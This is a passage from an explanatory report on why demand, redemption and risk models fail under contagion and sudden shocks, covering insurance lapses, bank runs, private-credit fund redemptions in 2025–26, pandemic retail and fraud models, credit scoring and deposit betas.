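Loisel and Milhaud expect two peaks because most customers stay if political leaders promise to guarantee their savings, but most might leave if they don't. Leaders of rich countries made such a promise for bank deposits and ordinary savings products early in the 2008 financial crisis. A moderate outcome is therefore less likely than either extreme, and an insurer needs enough capital for the higher peak. Loisel and Milhaud found that the extra capital is largest if correlation jumps while the gap is still small, for example after a rumour or a recommendation from journalists or brokers.

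This model has no clock. Barsotti, Milhaud and Salhi (2016), in *Lapse risk in life insurance*, added one by letting each surrender make further surrenders more likely for a while. The slides of Milhaud (2015), in *Mass lapse scenario in insurance, the use of a dynamic contagion process*, write the rate of surrenders at time t as

λ(t) = λ∞ + (λ₀ − λ∞)e^(−βt) + Σ Yᵢ e^(−β(t−Tᵢ)) + Σ Zⱼ e^(−β(t−Sⱼ))

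The surrender rate starts at λ₀ and, without surrenders or shocks, settles at its ordinary level λ∞. Each surrender, at time Tᵢ, raises the rate by Yᵢ, and each outside shock, at time Sⱼ, raises it by Zⱼ. Both increases fade at speed β. A shock occurs when the market interest rate exceeds the policy's interest rate by a fixed percentage. The insurer then raises the policy's rate to match the market, and the gap starts again from zero.

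Each surrender directly causes Y/β more on average, where Y is the average jump. If that ratio is 0.5, each surrender with an outside cause leads to an average of two in total, counting itself. At 0.9, the total is ten. At 1 or above, the process never settles down, so the model requires a ratio below 1.

In simulations by Barsotti and colleagues, standard stress tests could misestimate the expected number of lapses in extreme scenarios. This points to a weakness in the tests if contagion is real, but it doesn't show that policyholders behave this way. Milhaud's slides include one failure on real data, a logit model fitted to Spanish endowment policies from 2000 to 2005. It fitted those years well but predicted the surrenders of 2006 and 2007 badly, even though its inputs included financial variables. Milhaud raises correlation as a possible explanation but doesn't test it, and a change in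 the relationship between the inputs and surrenders would produce much the same result.

Contagion can also make a forecast badly wrong without bankrupting the insurer. Cheng, Hilpert and colleagues (2020), in *Surrender Contagion in Life Insurance*, found that contagion raised an insurer's modelled bankruptcy rate slightly at most, because customers who surrender their policies leave some assets with the insurer.

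### How a run starts

The copycats in these models follow others for no stated reason. The economic theory of bank runs gives a reason, and Diamond and Dybvig published the standard version in 1983.

In a simple example, 100 depositors each put €100 into a bank. The bank invests the €10,000 in a project that doubles the money if it runs to the end but returns only the original sum if the bank stops it early. A quarter of the depositors will need their money early, but nobody knows beforehand which ones. The bank therefore promises €110 to anyone who withdraws early, first come, first served, and divides what is left at the end among those who waited.

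If only the 25 people in need withdraw, the bank pays out €2,750. The remaining €7,250 doubles to €14,500, and each of the other 75 depositors gets about €193. They were right to wait, because withdrawing would have paid them only €110.

Now suppose everyone expects everyone else to withdraw. The bank stops the whole project and can pay 90 people in full and one in part. Anyone who waits gets nothing, so withdrawing is also the right decision. A depositor who expects more than about 82 withdrawals is better off withdrawing too, even if she doesn't need the money and has no doubts about the project.

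The bank is equally sound in both cases, so a model could not use data on its condition to predict which one will happen. Diamond and Dybvig's best-known remedy is deposit insurance, which removes the reason to withdraw before others do. But their theory doesn't give the probability of a run. *Literature review on non-maturity deposit stability* (Ahmed, Du and colleagues, 2026), written for the committee that sets international banking standards, contrasts this kind of panic with runs that start with bad news about a bank's solvency.

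Goldstein and Pauzner connected the two in 2005 with a model in which the project is risky and each depositor has slightly different information about its prospects. Suppose the project in the example doubles the money with probability q and otherwise loses everything, and depositors care only about their average payout. If only 25 people withdraw, waiting is worthwhile as long as q is above 57%. Below that, every depositor withdraws whatever the others do.

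A depositor who puts q slightly above 57% has a problem. Others will have received slightly worse information, and they will withdraw, which reduces what is left for her. So she withdraws as well. Someone with slightly better information has to reckon with her withdrawal, and the same reasoning carries upwards until the gain from waiting is large enough to make up for the risk. For a depositor exactly at that threshold, the number of people who withdraw is equally likely to be anything from 25 to 100. Averaging her payoffs over that range puts the threshold at about 80%. (The full proof also needs some level of q so good that waiting is safe regardless of what others do.)

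Below 57%, depositors run because the project is poor. Between 57% and 80%, they run because they expect others to, and those who could have waited would have been better off if they had all waited. A larger early payment makes this problem worse. Cutting the payment from €110 to €105 lowers the upper threshold from 80% to about 66%.

If everyone's information is nearly exact, about 25 people withdraw when q is 81%, and all 100 withdraw when it is 79%. A model trained on years in which q moved between 85% and 95% would estimate that the bank's condition had no effect on withdrawals. That estimate would be correct for those years, but the training data would not show the jump in withdrawals between 81% and 79%.

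### Common shocks and withdrawals that cause withdrawals

A common shock, such as a rise in market interest rates, gives many customers a reason to leave at the same time. Each would leave even if she thought no one else would. In contagion, some customers leave only because others have left or because they expect others to leave.

A model that scores customers one by one can, in principle, handle a shock that affects them all. Kiermayer points out that the interest rate can be an input for every policy, so that all the predicted probabilities rise together while the part of each decision specific to the customer stays independent. This works if the shock is measured and the training data contain enough variation in it.

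Contagion is a different problem, because customer k's probability then depends on what the other customers do:

P(yₖ = 1 | xₖ, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁, yₖ₊₁, …, yₙ)

A model of P(yₖ | xₖ) predicts whether each customer will leave without taking into account what other customers do. Suppose each customer's probability of leaving is 2% plus 0.6 times the share of customers who leave. In a normal quarter the share is 5%, since 2% + 0.6 × 5% = 5%, and a customer-by-customer model will learn 5%. Then bad news directly adds one percentage point to each customer's probability of leaving. A model that measured this direct effect perfectly would forecast 6%, but the actual share would be 7.5% because each extra departure prompts others. If the response to departures were steeper in the middle of its range, as in the bank example, there could be two stable shares, one low and one close to 100%.

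An analyst could add the share of customers who left last week to the model's inputs. That might help it detect slow contagion, if the training period includes examples of it. But last week's figure doesn't help when people react to what they expect others to do today, and it can't track a run as fast as the one at Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, which took two days.

It is also hard to tell from exit records which of the two mechanisms was at work, since both cause customers to leave in clusters. The distinction matters to a company or government choosing a response, because a guarantee can end a panic by removing the advantage of leaving early, but it won't stop customers who are leaving for a better interest rate elsewhere. One way to separate the mechanisms is to compare investment funds that suffered the same shock but differed in how much investors lost by leaving late.

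### Why leaving a fund early can pay

Analysts usually forecast a fund's flows from its recent returns and recent flows. A simple version is

flow next month = a + b × return this month + c × flow this month + error

The flow is the net amount that investors put in, as a share of the fund's assets. Fuller versions of the model add fees, fund size and market conditions. If b is 0.2, a return ten percentage points lower reduces next month's flow by two percentage points. The fitted b is an average over mostly ordinary months and many kinds of fund, and it does not measure how investors affect one another.

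Investors in a fund can affect one another because the fund pays those who leave the stated value of their shares, the net asset value (NAV), and those who stay bear the cost of raising the cash. For example, suppose a fund has 100 investors with equal shares and €10,000, made up of €500 in cash and €9,500 in loans that fetch only 90% of their stated value in a quick sale. If 20 investors leave, each gets €100. The fund has to sell €1,667 of loans to raise the €1,500 it is short of, and each remaining investor's share is then worth about €98. If 50 leave, the remaining shares are worth €90 each. An investor therefore gains more by leaving when she expects more of the others to leave.

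The same bad return should therefore cause larger outflows at a fund whose assets are hard to sell. In 2010, Chen, Goldstein and Jiang found this pattern in American mutual funds. A flow model that uses one value of b for all funds can't represent this difference.

*Semi-liquid private credit funds are facing their first real test* (Powell, 2026) reports that investors withdrew a net 4.7% of the assets of fixed-income mutual funds in the first quarter of 2020, when the pandemic reached Europe and America. Most of the withdrawals came in March. Falato, Goldstein and Hortaçsu studied daily data on corporate-bond funds and found the largest outflows at funds with illiquid assets and at funds exposed to industries that the pandemic hurt. The first finding is consistent with contagion, and the second with a common shock. Outflows reversed after the Federal Reserve offered to buy corporate bonds,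 but the reversal doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because the offer both raised bond prices and reduced the losses investors risked by withdrawing later than others.

### The private-credit redemptions of 2025–26

Private-credit funds lend directly to companies, and these loans are much harder to sell than bonds. The funds in the largest recent episode are mostly American business development companies (BDCs) that don't trade on an exchange. They are called semi-liquid because investors can get out only when the fund offers to buy back shares, usually up to 5% of all shares each quarter. Powell reports that semi-liquid private-credit funds grew from about $10 billion in 2019 to more than $300 billion in 2025, so anyone fitting a flow model to them had only a few years of data, nearly all from a boom.

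The largest is the Blackstone Private Credit Fund (BCRED). Its investors asked to redeem 1.8% of their shares in the third quarter of 2025, 4.5% in the fourth and 7.9% in the first quarter of 2026, according to JPMorgan figures in Earnout Investor Club's *The Gate Swings Shut* (2026). Requests then reached about 10%. The simplest forecast, that each quarter will match the last, would have been too low three times in a row, by between 2 and 3.5 percentage points. Past returns would hardly have improved the forecast, since the fund was still up 0.9% for the year in September 2026, according to KSL's *Blackstone private credit fund maintains 5% cap as redemption requests remain elevated* (2026). Investors were worried about lending standards and that AI might put software companies, which are major borrowers, out of business.

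The table shows the amounts requested and paid across the industry, as counted by Robert A. Stanger, a firm that tracks these funds. It also shows the requests at BCRED and at Blue Owl Credit Income Corp. (OCIC), another of the largest funds. The industry figures are from AltsWire (2026) for the first quarter, Cobalt Intelligence's *Blackstone and Blue Owl Cap Payouts* (2026) for the second, and *KKR's K-FITS Met All Redemption Requests* (2026) for the 19 funds that had reported on the third by early October. The latest BCRED figure is from Reuters' *Blackstone's $75 bn private credit fund sees redemptions dip, new sales lag* (2026), and the OCIC figures are from Roberts's *Private Credit Redemptions* (2026).

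| Quarter of 2026 | Industry, requested | Industry, paid | BCRED, share of shares requested | OCIC, share of shares requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $13.9 billion | $7.4 billion | 7.9% | 21.9% |
| Second | $15.6 billion | $5.9 billion | about 10% | 18.8% |
| Third | $13.8 billion | about $5.6 billion | about 10% | 16.8% |
| Fourth | | | about 9% | |

Counts of redemption requests differ somewhat. Bloomberg's *Private Credit BDC Redemptions Exceed Fundraising for First Time* (2026) put first-quarter requests at more than $15 billion. The largest requests relative to a fund's size were at Blue Owl's technology fund, OTIC. Its investors asked to redeem 40.7% of the shares in the first quarter, according to CNBC figures in Ferrante's *Private Credit Q1 Scorecard* (2026), and still asked to redeem 39.0% in the third.

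Both Blue Owl funds applied the 5% limit in each of the first three quarters. Blackstone paid in full in the first quarter and applied the limit from the second. Another fund met requests for 8.5% of its shares by buying back 6.8% itself and having its parent company, Brookfield, buy the other 1.7%. Funds run by Goldman Sachs and Fidelity met every request in the second quarter.

When requests exceed the limit, the fund pays everyone the same fraction of their request, equal to the limit divided by the total share requested. With a 5% limit and requests for 10%, each investor gets half of what she asked for and must ask again next quarter for the rest. A BCRED investor who did this from the second quarter to the fourth would have received nearly 90% of her money. Based on the figures in the table, an investor who asked in each of the first three quarters would have received about 60% at OCIC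 and roughly a third at OTIC.

The limits also make the records misleading as training data. Amounts paid stay at 5% whether investors want 10% or 40%, so a model trained on them would learn that outflows never exceed 5%. Requests overstate how much investors want to withdraw. OCIC's three quarters of requests add up to 57.5% of its shares, but this counts many investors two or three times, because most third-quarter requests were resubmissions, according to a Reuters report cited by Roberts. Powell adds that an investor who wants $10,000 and expects to get half of her request may ask for $20,000. A forecaster would need to know who was asking for the first time and how much they wanted, but the published totals don't include either.

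A fund's cash position also depends on new money, which fell sharply in the same months. Blue Vault's *BDC Fundraising Hits a Multi-Year Low* (2026) reports that non-listed BDCs raised $2.0 billion in the second quarter of 2026, down 82% from a year earlier. Separate forecasts of money in and money out would each have been too optimistic, and combining them would have compounded the errors.

Whether this was a run is disputed. The Investment Company Institute, which represents fund managers, argues in *Private Credit Funds Are Working Precisely As Designed To* that the limits worked as intended and that no liquidity crisis turned into a credit crisis, as one did at Silicon Valley Bank. *Private credit's problem isn't illiquidity* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, also doesn't treat the use of limits as a failure in itself, though it says they can reveal deeper trouble at funds that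 relied on optimistic valuations or endless inflows. But a mass withdrawal is a run if investors have more reason to leave because others are leaving, even if the fund survives.

Fang, Goldstein and Zeng (2026), in *The Fragility of Semi-Liquid Private Credit Funds*, conclude that the limits reduce this incentive without removing it. In the example of the fund with 100 investors, a 5% limit means that cash covers the five people who leave in the first quarter, and the others lose nothing. By the next quarter the cash is gone, so the fund has to sell loans at a discount, and each remaining investor loses about 60 cents. Real funds are in a similar position. According to Powell, their cash averages 5.6% of net assets, barely more than one quarter's payout. They must distribute most of their income as dividends, and loans worth less than 0.5% of net assets mature in any quarter. So they sell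 loans, borrow or delay payment, and Fang and colleagues find that the investors who remain bear the cost.

If the stated values are too high, investors gain even more by leaving early. Roberts notes that BDCs listed on an exchange trade at a median of about 88 cents per dollar of stated value, while an unlisted fund buys back shares at the full stated value. Some of that gap may reflect investors' mood more than the value of the loans.

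The best evidence for contagion comes from comparing funds after worries about software companies began in 2025. Funds with more software loans lost more money, as a common shock would predict. However, Powell reports that the difference was larger in funds with fewer liquid assets, more debt or more inflated valuations, where investors who stay stand to lose the most. This comparison can separate contagion from a common shock, but not cleanly, because a fund with high debt and generous valuations may just be a worse fund that investors would want to leave anyway. The sample also covers a short period dominated by one shock, and the paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

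The common shock alone seems to explain many of the redemption requests. In *BDC Redemption Requests Exceed 10% in Q2*, an analysis for the research firm Octus, Wang (2026) names software exposure as their strongest driver. Investors in the median fund asked to redeem only 3.24% of shares in the second quarter, compared with an average of 11.12% weighted by fund size. Most funds therefore stayed below their limits, and their investors had little reason to fear being last to withdraw.

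## Purchases and payments in the 2020 pandemic and later shocks

Panic buying resembles a bank run because a shopper who expects others to empty the shelves has a reason to buy today, even if her cupboards are full and factories are working normally. In March 2020, it coincided with the lockdowns, a common shock that closed shops and kept people at home. Soon afterwards, governments supported people who had lost work and banks let borrowers postpone payments, which created a different disturbance for lenders' models.

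### A supermarket's forecast in March 2020

A supermarket might use a model that forecasts daily sales of dried pasta from recent sales, the day of the week, the season, the price and any promotion. The model has learned from past years that Saturdays are busy and that a promotion raises sales by half. On a Tuesday in early March 2020, all of these inputs look ordinary, so the model forecasts the usual 100 packs, but shoppers want 200. The relationship between the inputs and demand has changed, which is called concept drift, and the inputs do not show it.

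Adding lockdowns to a model's inputs would not have helped in time, because British shoppers began to buy differently two weeks before the government announced the lockdown on 23 March, according to *The impact of COVID-19 on the UK fresh food supply chain* (2020). The timing varied by product, and sales of fresh food did not pick up much until the week ending 15 March. They peaked a week later, and a week after that they were just below 2019 levels in several categories.

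The model's forecasts can still be unreliable once the new sales enter its training data, because the till records what people bought, not what they wanted. If the pasta runs out at noon after 130 packs are sold, the till records 130 sales that day and zero the next day if the shelf is still empty. Fildes, Kolassa and Ma, in *Post-script*, a review of retail forecasting written in September 2021, explain that retailers had to find such days, as well as the panic purchases just before the shelves emptied, and mark them as uninformative. Promotions on staples such as olive oil also had enormous effects on sales early in the pandemic, probably because people were hoarding. A model trained on those weeks would greatly overestimate the effect of the next promotion.

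The pandemic changed sales of different products by very different amounts, so applying one correction to every product's forecast would not have been enough. Tabak Kizgin, Alp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning-based sales forecasting during crises*, compared sales before and during the pandemic at a Turkish women's clothing chain with 284 shops. Average sales fell by 20%, but knitwear sales fell by only 3%, sales of boots and cosmetics fell by more than half, and sweatshirt sales rose by over 35%. The chain did not offer its beachwear for sale because it expected no demand, so its records cannot show whether that expectation was right.

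Sleiman, Mazyad and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting Sales Profiles of Products in an Exceptional Context*, grouped a French fashion retailer's 2019 products by how their sales built up over the season. They then trained a random forest to predict from a new product's features which of four patterns its sales would follow. The most important feature was the week the product first went on sale. They used actual sales from the first six weeks of 2020 to set the expected quantities.

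The pandemic did not change the fabric, style or launch date of a blouse launched in January, so its sales forecast stayed the same. Online sales dropped steeply between weeks 6 and 13 of 2020 and then recovered steadily. By week 18 the retailer had to decide which stock to keep for when its shops reopened, and the original forecasts were useless for that.

Sleiman and colleagues therefore fitted a correction to the gap between forecast and actual sales in weeks 13 to 17, and tested it on the following four weeks. It reduced the error in all 16 product groups, by between about a third and 99%. The gain is large, but it is measured against a forecast that ignored the pandemic, which no buyer would have followed by then. The more useful finding is that, for blouses, a correction that changed over time did better than a constant one in seven of eight comparisons. The effect of the crisis was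 changing, so a correction fitted a month earlier was already out of date.

### Instacart's item-availability model

Instacart is an American online grocery service whose shoppers collect customers' orders from supermarkets. One of its machine-learning models predicts whether an item will be on the shelf when the shopper arrives. If the predicted chance is low, the app suggests that the customer choose a replacement. The model learns from shoppers' reports of whether they found each item.

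The original press report is Vanian's (2020) *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*, in *Fortune*. Starting in mid-March 2020, the accuracy measure Instacart used for this model fell from 93% to 61%. If the measure is the share of predictions that were correct, errors rose from 7 to 39 in every 100 predictions.

The fall in accuracy does not measure how much worse the model had become at telling scarce items from plentiful ones. A model that predicted "in stock" for everything would be right as often as items were in stock, so its accuracy would also fall when shelves emptied. Knowing how many items shoppers found would make it possible to separate the two effects, but Vanian does not report this.

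In response, Instacart's engineers cut the model's training window from several weeks to at most ten days, ran the model on the company's hundreds of millions of items every hour instead of every three, and readjusted its settings. By June, accuracy had recovered to about 85%, but the model still made twice as many errors as before the pandemic. Some of the recovery may have come from shops restocking their shelves. The effect of the shorter window alone is unknown, because Instacart made the changes together and Vanian gives no results for an unchanged model.

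Instacart could use a short window more easily than most companies because its orders had grown so much. Instacart's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic* gives the growth as 500% over the year before, which means six times as many orders. If shoppers' reports grew in proportion, ten days in spring 2020 produced as many reports as 60 days a year earlier. A shop whose sales had not grown would have lost most of its data by making the same cut.

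### How much forecast errors rose

Retailers published very little about their own forecasting errors. By September 2021, Fildes and colleagues had found no research on how the pandemic affected forecasting at individual retailers, and they suspected that retail forecasters were too busy to work with academics. The clearest measurements of forecast error before, during and after the lockdowns come from hospitals and electricity grids, which also forecast demand largely from the calendar and recent history.

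*The Accuracy of Predictive Analytics in Forecasting Emergency Department Volume* compares four forecasting methods at four hospital emergency departments. It measures error as the average gap between forecast and actual volume, as a percentage of actual volume (the mean absolute percentage error). The error was 3.88% in the 23 months before the pandemic, 15.21% in the 25 months during it and 6.45% in the 14 months afterwards.

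The spike in errors was shorter for a model predicting the number of operations at a single hospital. *Daily surgery caseload prediction* reports errors of 12% in January 2020, 9% in February, 21% in March, 59% in April, 17% in May and 10% in June. A lockdown and restrictions on non-urgent surgery cut the number of operations in April. Once operations resumed, a model built on the old patterns worked about as well as before.

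Percentage error treats rises and falls in demand differently, so it is a poor guide to how a supermarket was affected. If a forecast is 100 units and demand halves to 50, the error is 100% of actual demand. If demand doubles to 200, the error is only 50%, although the forecast misses by twice as many units.

During the lockdown in France, weekday electricity consumption came to follow the daily pattern of a Saturday, so an input such as "Tuesday" no longer predicted the same demand as in the training data. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (2020) reports forecast errors of around 5% in the first weeks, high enough that experts had to correct the forecasts.

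*In Search of Deep Learning Architectures for Load Forecasting* (2023) reports that most of the neural networks it tested on Portuguese electricity demand were less accurate on average in 2020 than in earlier tests, even after retraining with an additional year of data. Errors rose markedly in spring and summer. One of the three types of network lost much less accuracy than the other two during the lockdown, so the choice of model made some difference. However, a single country's lockdown is too little evidence to recommend that type for the next crisis.

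### Long and short training windows

Instacart's machine-learning director described the shorter window as a trade-off between the volume of data and its freshness. A product with average sales of 100 units a day shows how the trade-off works. Sales suddenly jump to 200, and the retailer forecasts tomorrow's sales as the average of the last N days. Ten days after the jump, a 60-day average still contains 50 old days:

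(50 × 100 + 10 × 200) / 60 ≈ 117

A 10-day average contains only new days, so it gives 200.

The short window gives a noisier average because it covers fewer days. If sales vary independently from day to day with a standard deviation of 30, the standard error of an N-day average is 30/√N, or 3.9 units for 60 days and 9.5 for ten. In this example the extra noise is much smaller than the long window's shortfall of 83 units. Ten days after a lasting jump, the short window has the smaller expected squared error (squared bias plus variance) if the jump exceeds about ten units.

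Even in calm periods, the short window makes forecasts only slightly less accurate when the retailer just needs an average. Tomorrow's sales will differ from their mean by about 30 units whichever window is used. With the noise in the average included, the typical forecast error is 30.2 units for the long window and 31.5 for the short one. The short window reduces accuracy much more for a model with many effects to estimate, because ten days contain only one or two Saturdays and may contain no promotion.

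Suppose the panic ends after ten days. Customers have full cupboards, so sales drop to 80 a day for the next ten days and then return to 100. The table shows the total of each window's daily errors, leaving out random noise and assuming the retailer records true demand.

| Ten-day period | Actual sales per day | Total error, 10-day average | Total error, 60-day average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panic | 200 | 550 too low | 925 too low |
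| Full cupboards | 80 | 660 too high | 352 too high |
| Back to normal | 100 | 110 too low | 133 too high |

On the first day after the panic, the 10-day average is still 200 units, which is 120 too high, while the 60-day average is only 37 too high. Ten days later, the 10-day average has fallen to match the lower sales to customers with full cupboards, just as they start buying normally again. Its errors over the whole month total 1,320 units, compared with 1,410 for the 60-day average. The retailer that switched to the 10-day average has fewer empty shelves but more surplus stock. That trade-off may be worthwhile for pasta, which keeps, but not for lettuce, which spoils quickly.

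If sales had stayed at 200, the short window's forecast would have been correct from the eleventh day on, while the 60-day average would have fallen short by another 2,125 units before it caught up. The right window therefore depends on how long the new behaviour will last, which the first ten days of sales do not show.

Real demand in 2020 included both short-lived and longer-lasting changes. British sales of fresh food dipped just after the peak, though by much less than in the example, and most of the hospital operations that disappeared in April were back by June. A hospital that had retrained its model only on April's figures would have planned for very few operations in May. But Fildes and colleagues expected demand for face masks and hand sanitiser to stay higher for years. They also suggest adding indicator variables for the different phases of the pandemic so that the model can keep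 what it learned earlier about seasons and promotions, though someone still has to decide which changes will last.

A forecaster can also combine forecasts from the two windows. *Fast Forecasting of Unstable Data Streams for On-Demand Service Platforms* (Hu, Rombouts and Wilms, 2023) presents a method developed for a European delivery platform that needed hourly forecasts for 294 areas of the United Kingdom. After a sudden change in the forecast errors, the method combines a forecast from the full history with one from only the data since the break. In the example, equal weights would give a forecast of about 158 on the tenth day of the panic. That is too low while the panic lasts, but if the panic ends the next day, the forecast is 78 units too high instead of 120.

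Between April 2020 and March 2021, the competing methods' errors were on average 1% to 20% larger than the new method's. The gap was largest for a naive method that estimates nothing and smallest for exponential smoothing, a 1950s technique that gives recent data more weight and so adapts somewhat without any special treatment of breaks. The new method was therefore only slightly more accurate than a good simple one, although Hu and colleagues' fastest version also ran more than 45 times faster than exponential smoothing. They estimate that better forecasts could save the platform up to about £3 million a year, depending on the method it would otherwise use.

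The evidence about windows from the emergency departments is weaker. A version of exponential smoothing with a 12-month setting did best at three of them during the pandemic, with an average error of 8.92%, and a 24-month setting did best afterwards. However, the 12-month version had also done best before the pandemic, so faster adaptation alone cannot explain its success.

### Fraud detection on card payments

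Payments changed along with purchases, as customers who had rarely shopped online began to do so regularly. A fraud model learns from labelled examples to distinguish fraudulent payments from honest ones, so it depends on what both look like.

In *Comparative Evaluation of Anomaly Detection Methods for Fraud Detection* (2023), Thimonier, Popineau and colleagues used online card payments from a major French bank. They used LightGBM, a boosted-tree program, to train a separate model for each of two countries on three-quarters of the payments from 2018–19. They then tested the models on the remaining quarter and on payments from 2020–21.

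| | Country A, 2018–19 | Country A, 2020–21 | Country B, 2018–19 | Country B, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.900 | 0.665 | 0.935 | 0.755 |
| Share of alerts that were fraud | 21.5% | 0.7% | 17.2% | 0.5% |

For the second row, the model raised as many alerts as there were frauds in the test data. In country A, about one alert in five was correct on the older payments and about one in 140 on the newer ones. The AUC alone understates the damage because fraud is so rare that a model can rank most payments sensibly and still fill its short list of alerts with honest customers' payments.

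These figures do not isolate the effect of the pandemic. Thimonier and colleagues merged two separate datasets, one for each period. Fraudsters also change their methods over any two years, and the older test payments came from the same period as the training data, which inflates the baseline score. The comparison does show how badly a boosted-tree model can perform when a bank leaves it unchanged through such a period. Thimonier and colleagues recommend retraining, but they did not test a retrained model on the newer payments.

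They also tested anomaly detectors, which learn only from honest payments and flag whatever looks unusual. Such detectors are meant to keep working when fraudsters change their methods. One of the steadiest, ECOD, had an AUC of 0.622 in country A on the older payments and 0.625 on the newer ones, but it was not very accurate to begin with. Another detector's AUC fell from 0.689 to 0.556. The case for anomaly detectors depends on honest customers behaving as before, but their behaviour changed in 2020.

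### Relief payments, loan deferrals and credit scores

In the retail and fraud cases, customers' behaviour changed faster than the models, but in lending, governments and lenders changed how losing a job affected repayment. A credit model trained before 2020 had learned that unemployed borrowers miss payments much more often than employed ones. Unemployment then soared, but two kinds of relief weakened the link between unemployment and missed payments.

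Relief payments changed borrowers' behaviour by replacing lost income so that they could keep paying. In the United States, the CARES Act of March 2020 added $600 a week to unemployment benefit. Deferrals let borrowers skip payments without a mark on their record, which changed what lenders' data showed about them. Under the same act, a lender that agreed to a deferral had to keep reporting the loan as up to date if it had been so before.

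In the invented example from the section on learned relationships, 20% of unemployed borrowers and 2% of employed ones fell behind, so the lender forecasts that 3.8% of all borrowers will fall behind when a tenth are out of work. If relief payments cut the rate among the unemployed from 20% to 8%, and half of those who would still have missed a payment get a deferral, only 4% of unemployed borrowers have a missed payment on record. The overall share is then 2.2%. Because its forecast is too high, the lender may turn down good customers or set aside more money than it needs.

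A model retrained on these records makes the opposite error. It learns that losing a job raises the risk only from 2% to 4%. If relief ends while a tenth of borrowers are still unemployed, the model forecasts 2.2%, but the true share goes back to 3.8%. Shortening the training window, as Instacart did, would make this worse, because a short window might contain only months of relief.

Credit scores have the same weakness, since they depend heavily on whether people have paid on time. The average FICO score, the most widely used credit score in the United States, rose by about seven points between 2019 and 2020, although unemployment reached almost 15% in April 2020. Part of the rise was genuine, because many households used relief money to pay down their credit cards. But a borrower who had stopped paying under a deferral could have the same clean record as one who had paid every month. A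 lender using only the score could not tell the two apart, so deferrals threatened the score's ability to rank borrowers by risk as well as its calibration.

Under the British government's Bounce Back Loan scheme, businesses could borrow without any assessment of their creditworthiness, and the state guaranteed the whole loan. Businesses made more than 1.6 million applications between March and October 2020. Lenders' records for those months therefore include many businesses that their usual models might have rejected. These records can fill the gap that rejected applicants normally leave in the training data, but they describe borrowers under unusually generous terms.

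### The Bank of England's survey

The broadest evidence on banks' models in the first months of the pandemic comes from a Bank of England survey in August 2020. In *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020) report answers from 17 British banks and nine foreign banks with British operations, which together held around 88% of UK bank assets. About 35% of the banks, or roughly nine, said the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine-learning models.

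Bholat and colleagues think the likely cause was large movements in the economy, such as rising unemployment, together with mortgage deferrals. These forced banks to recalibrate traditional models as well as machine-learning ones, so the survey is not evidence that machine learning coped worse than older methods. Half the banks surveyed said that machine learning and data science had become more important to their future operations, and none said they had become less important.

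Each bank gave one answer for all its applications, from customer service to fraud and credit, so the result does not mean that the pandemic harmed a third of all models or that the other two-thirds of banks had no problem. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021), a follow-up on the same survey, adds that the answers describe the size of the effects only as "small" or "large" and do not show what they meant for banks' finances. A bank learns within days that its forecast of customer enquiries was wrong, but it may need a year or more to discover errors in its credit models. In August 2020 many borrowers were still receiving support, so those errors had hardly had time to appear.

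Smaller banks reported making more use of models and data from outside suppliers. Bholat and colleagues warn that if many banks use the same supplier's model, they may act alike, and the model's mistakes could then affect the whole financial system.

### The inflation of 2022

The next large shock to shopping was inflation, which reached some retailers just as pandemic habits were fading. In May 2022 the American chain Target reported inventories 43% higher than a year earlier. Shoppers had moved away from televisions, kitchen appliances and garden furniture, which had sold well while people were stuck at home. In June the company announced markdowns and order cancellations. This looks like the overshoot in the window example, stretched over two years. But late deliveries also contributed to the surplus, and the inventory figure does not show whether a model or a human buyer had expected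 the boom to last.

Inflation also causes an error that the lockdowns didn't. In ordinary years, a model learns the effect of prices mostly from times when one brand changes its price and its rivals don't. A 10% increase might cut that brand's sales by 20%, largely because shoppers switch to another brand. In 2022 most brands raised their prices within months of one another, so switching saved shoppers much less. A model with only the brand's own price as an input would still forecast a 20% drop. Adding rivals' prices would help if those prices had varied enough in the training data.

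Retail forecasting improved between the two shocks, at least under ordinary conditions. In 2019, Fildes and colleagues had found only weak evidence for machine learning. Two years later, they judged it better than traditional methods for large groups of related products, if a single model learns from all of them together. Their main evidence was a forecasting competition on Walmart's sales, in which nearly all the leading entries worked this way. The top entry still beat a version of exponential smoothing on only 58.5% of the sales series for individual products in individual shops. The competition's data ended in 2016, so it did not test the methods during a pandemic or high inflation.

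Companies had also learned to react faster. *Retail Analytics in the New Normal* (2023) argues that, because further waves of panic buying followed the one in March 2020, retailers should retrain their models routinely and look for unusual demand before a full wave arrives. Faster retraining shortens the period of error after a change but does not help forecast the change itself. It is unclear whether retail models were better prepared in 2022 than in 2020. A proper test would run the same retailer's old and new models on both shocks, but published comparisons of that kind are hard to find.

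## Bank deposits and the runs of 2023

A bank can go ten years without discovering that its estimate of how long depositors will stay is wrong, whereas a retailer finds out within days that a demand forecast was wrong. Little tests the bank's estimate until interest rates rise steeply or depositors panic, and both happened in 2022 and 2023. Most of the banks' deposit models combined conventional statistical methods with assumptions set by hand.

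### From a current account to an assumed maturity

A bank usually starts by splitting its non-maturity deposits in two. The stable core is the part it expects to keep through ordinary ups and downs, and it treats the rest as money that could leave tomorrow. It then estimates a decay rate, the share of the core that leaves each year. If D is the total, c the core share and d the decay rate, the core money still in the bank after t years is

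B(t) = c × D × (1 − d)ᵗ

and the average euro of core money stays for −1 / ln(1 − d) years.

An analyst can estimate the decay rate, d, by following the accounts that existed on a given date. If they held €1,000 million then, €900 million a year later and €810 million after two years, d is 10% a year and the average stay is about 9.5 years. Small errors in d change the average stay a great deal. It is 19.5 years if d is 5% and 6.2 years if d is 15%. Few banks have followed the same accounts for that long, so a long assumed maturity is mostly extrapolation.

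The bank also needs to know what the deposits will cost. The deposit beta is the share of a change in market interest rates that it passes on to depositors:

β = change in deposit rate / change in market rate

A bank-wide beta can turn out wrong even if the estimate for each type of account is right. Suppose a bank has €90 billion of deposits, with 80% in current accounts that pay no interest and 20% in savings accounts with a beta of 0.6. Its overall beta is 0.12, so it expects a four-point rise in market rates to cost it 0.48% of deposits, or €432 million a year. But the same rise gives customers a reason to move idle cash. If half of the current-account money moves into the bank's own savings accounts, the overall beta triples to 0.36 and the cost rises to 1.44% of deposits, or about €1.3 billion a year.

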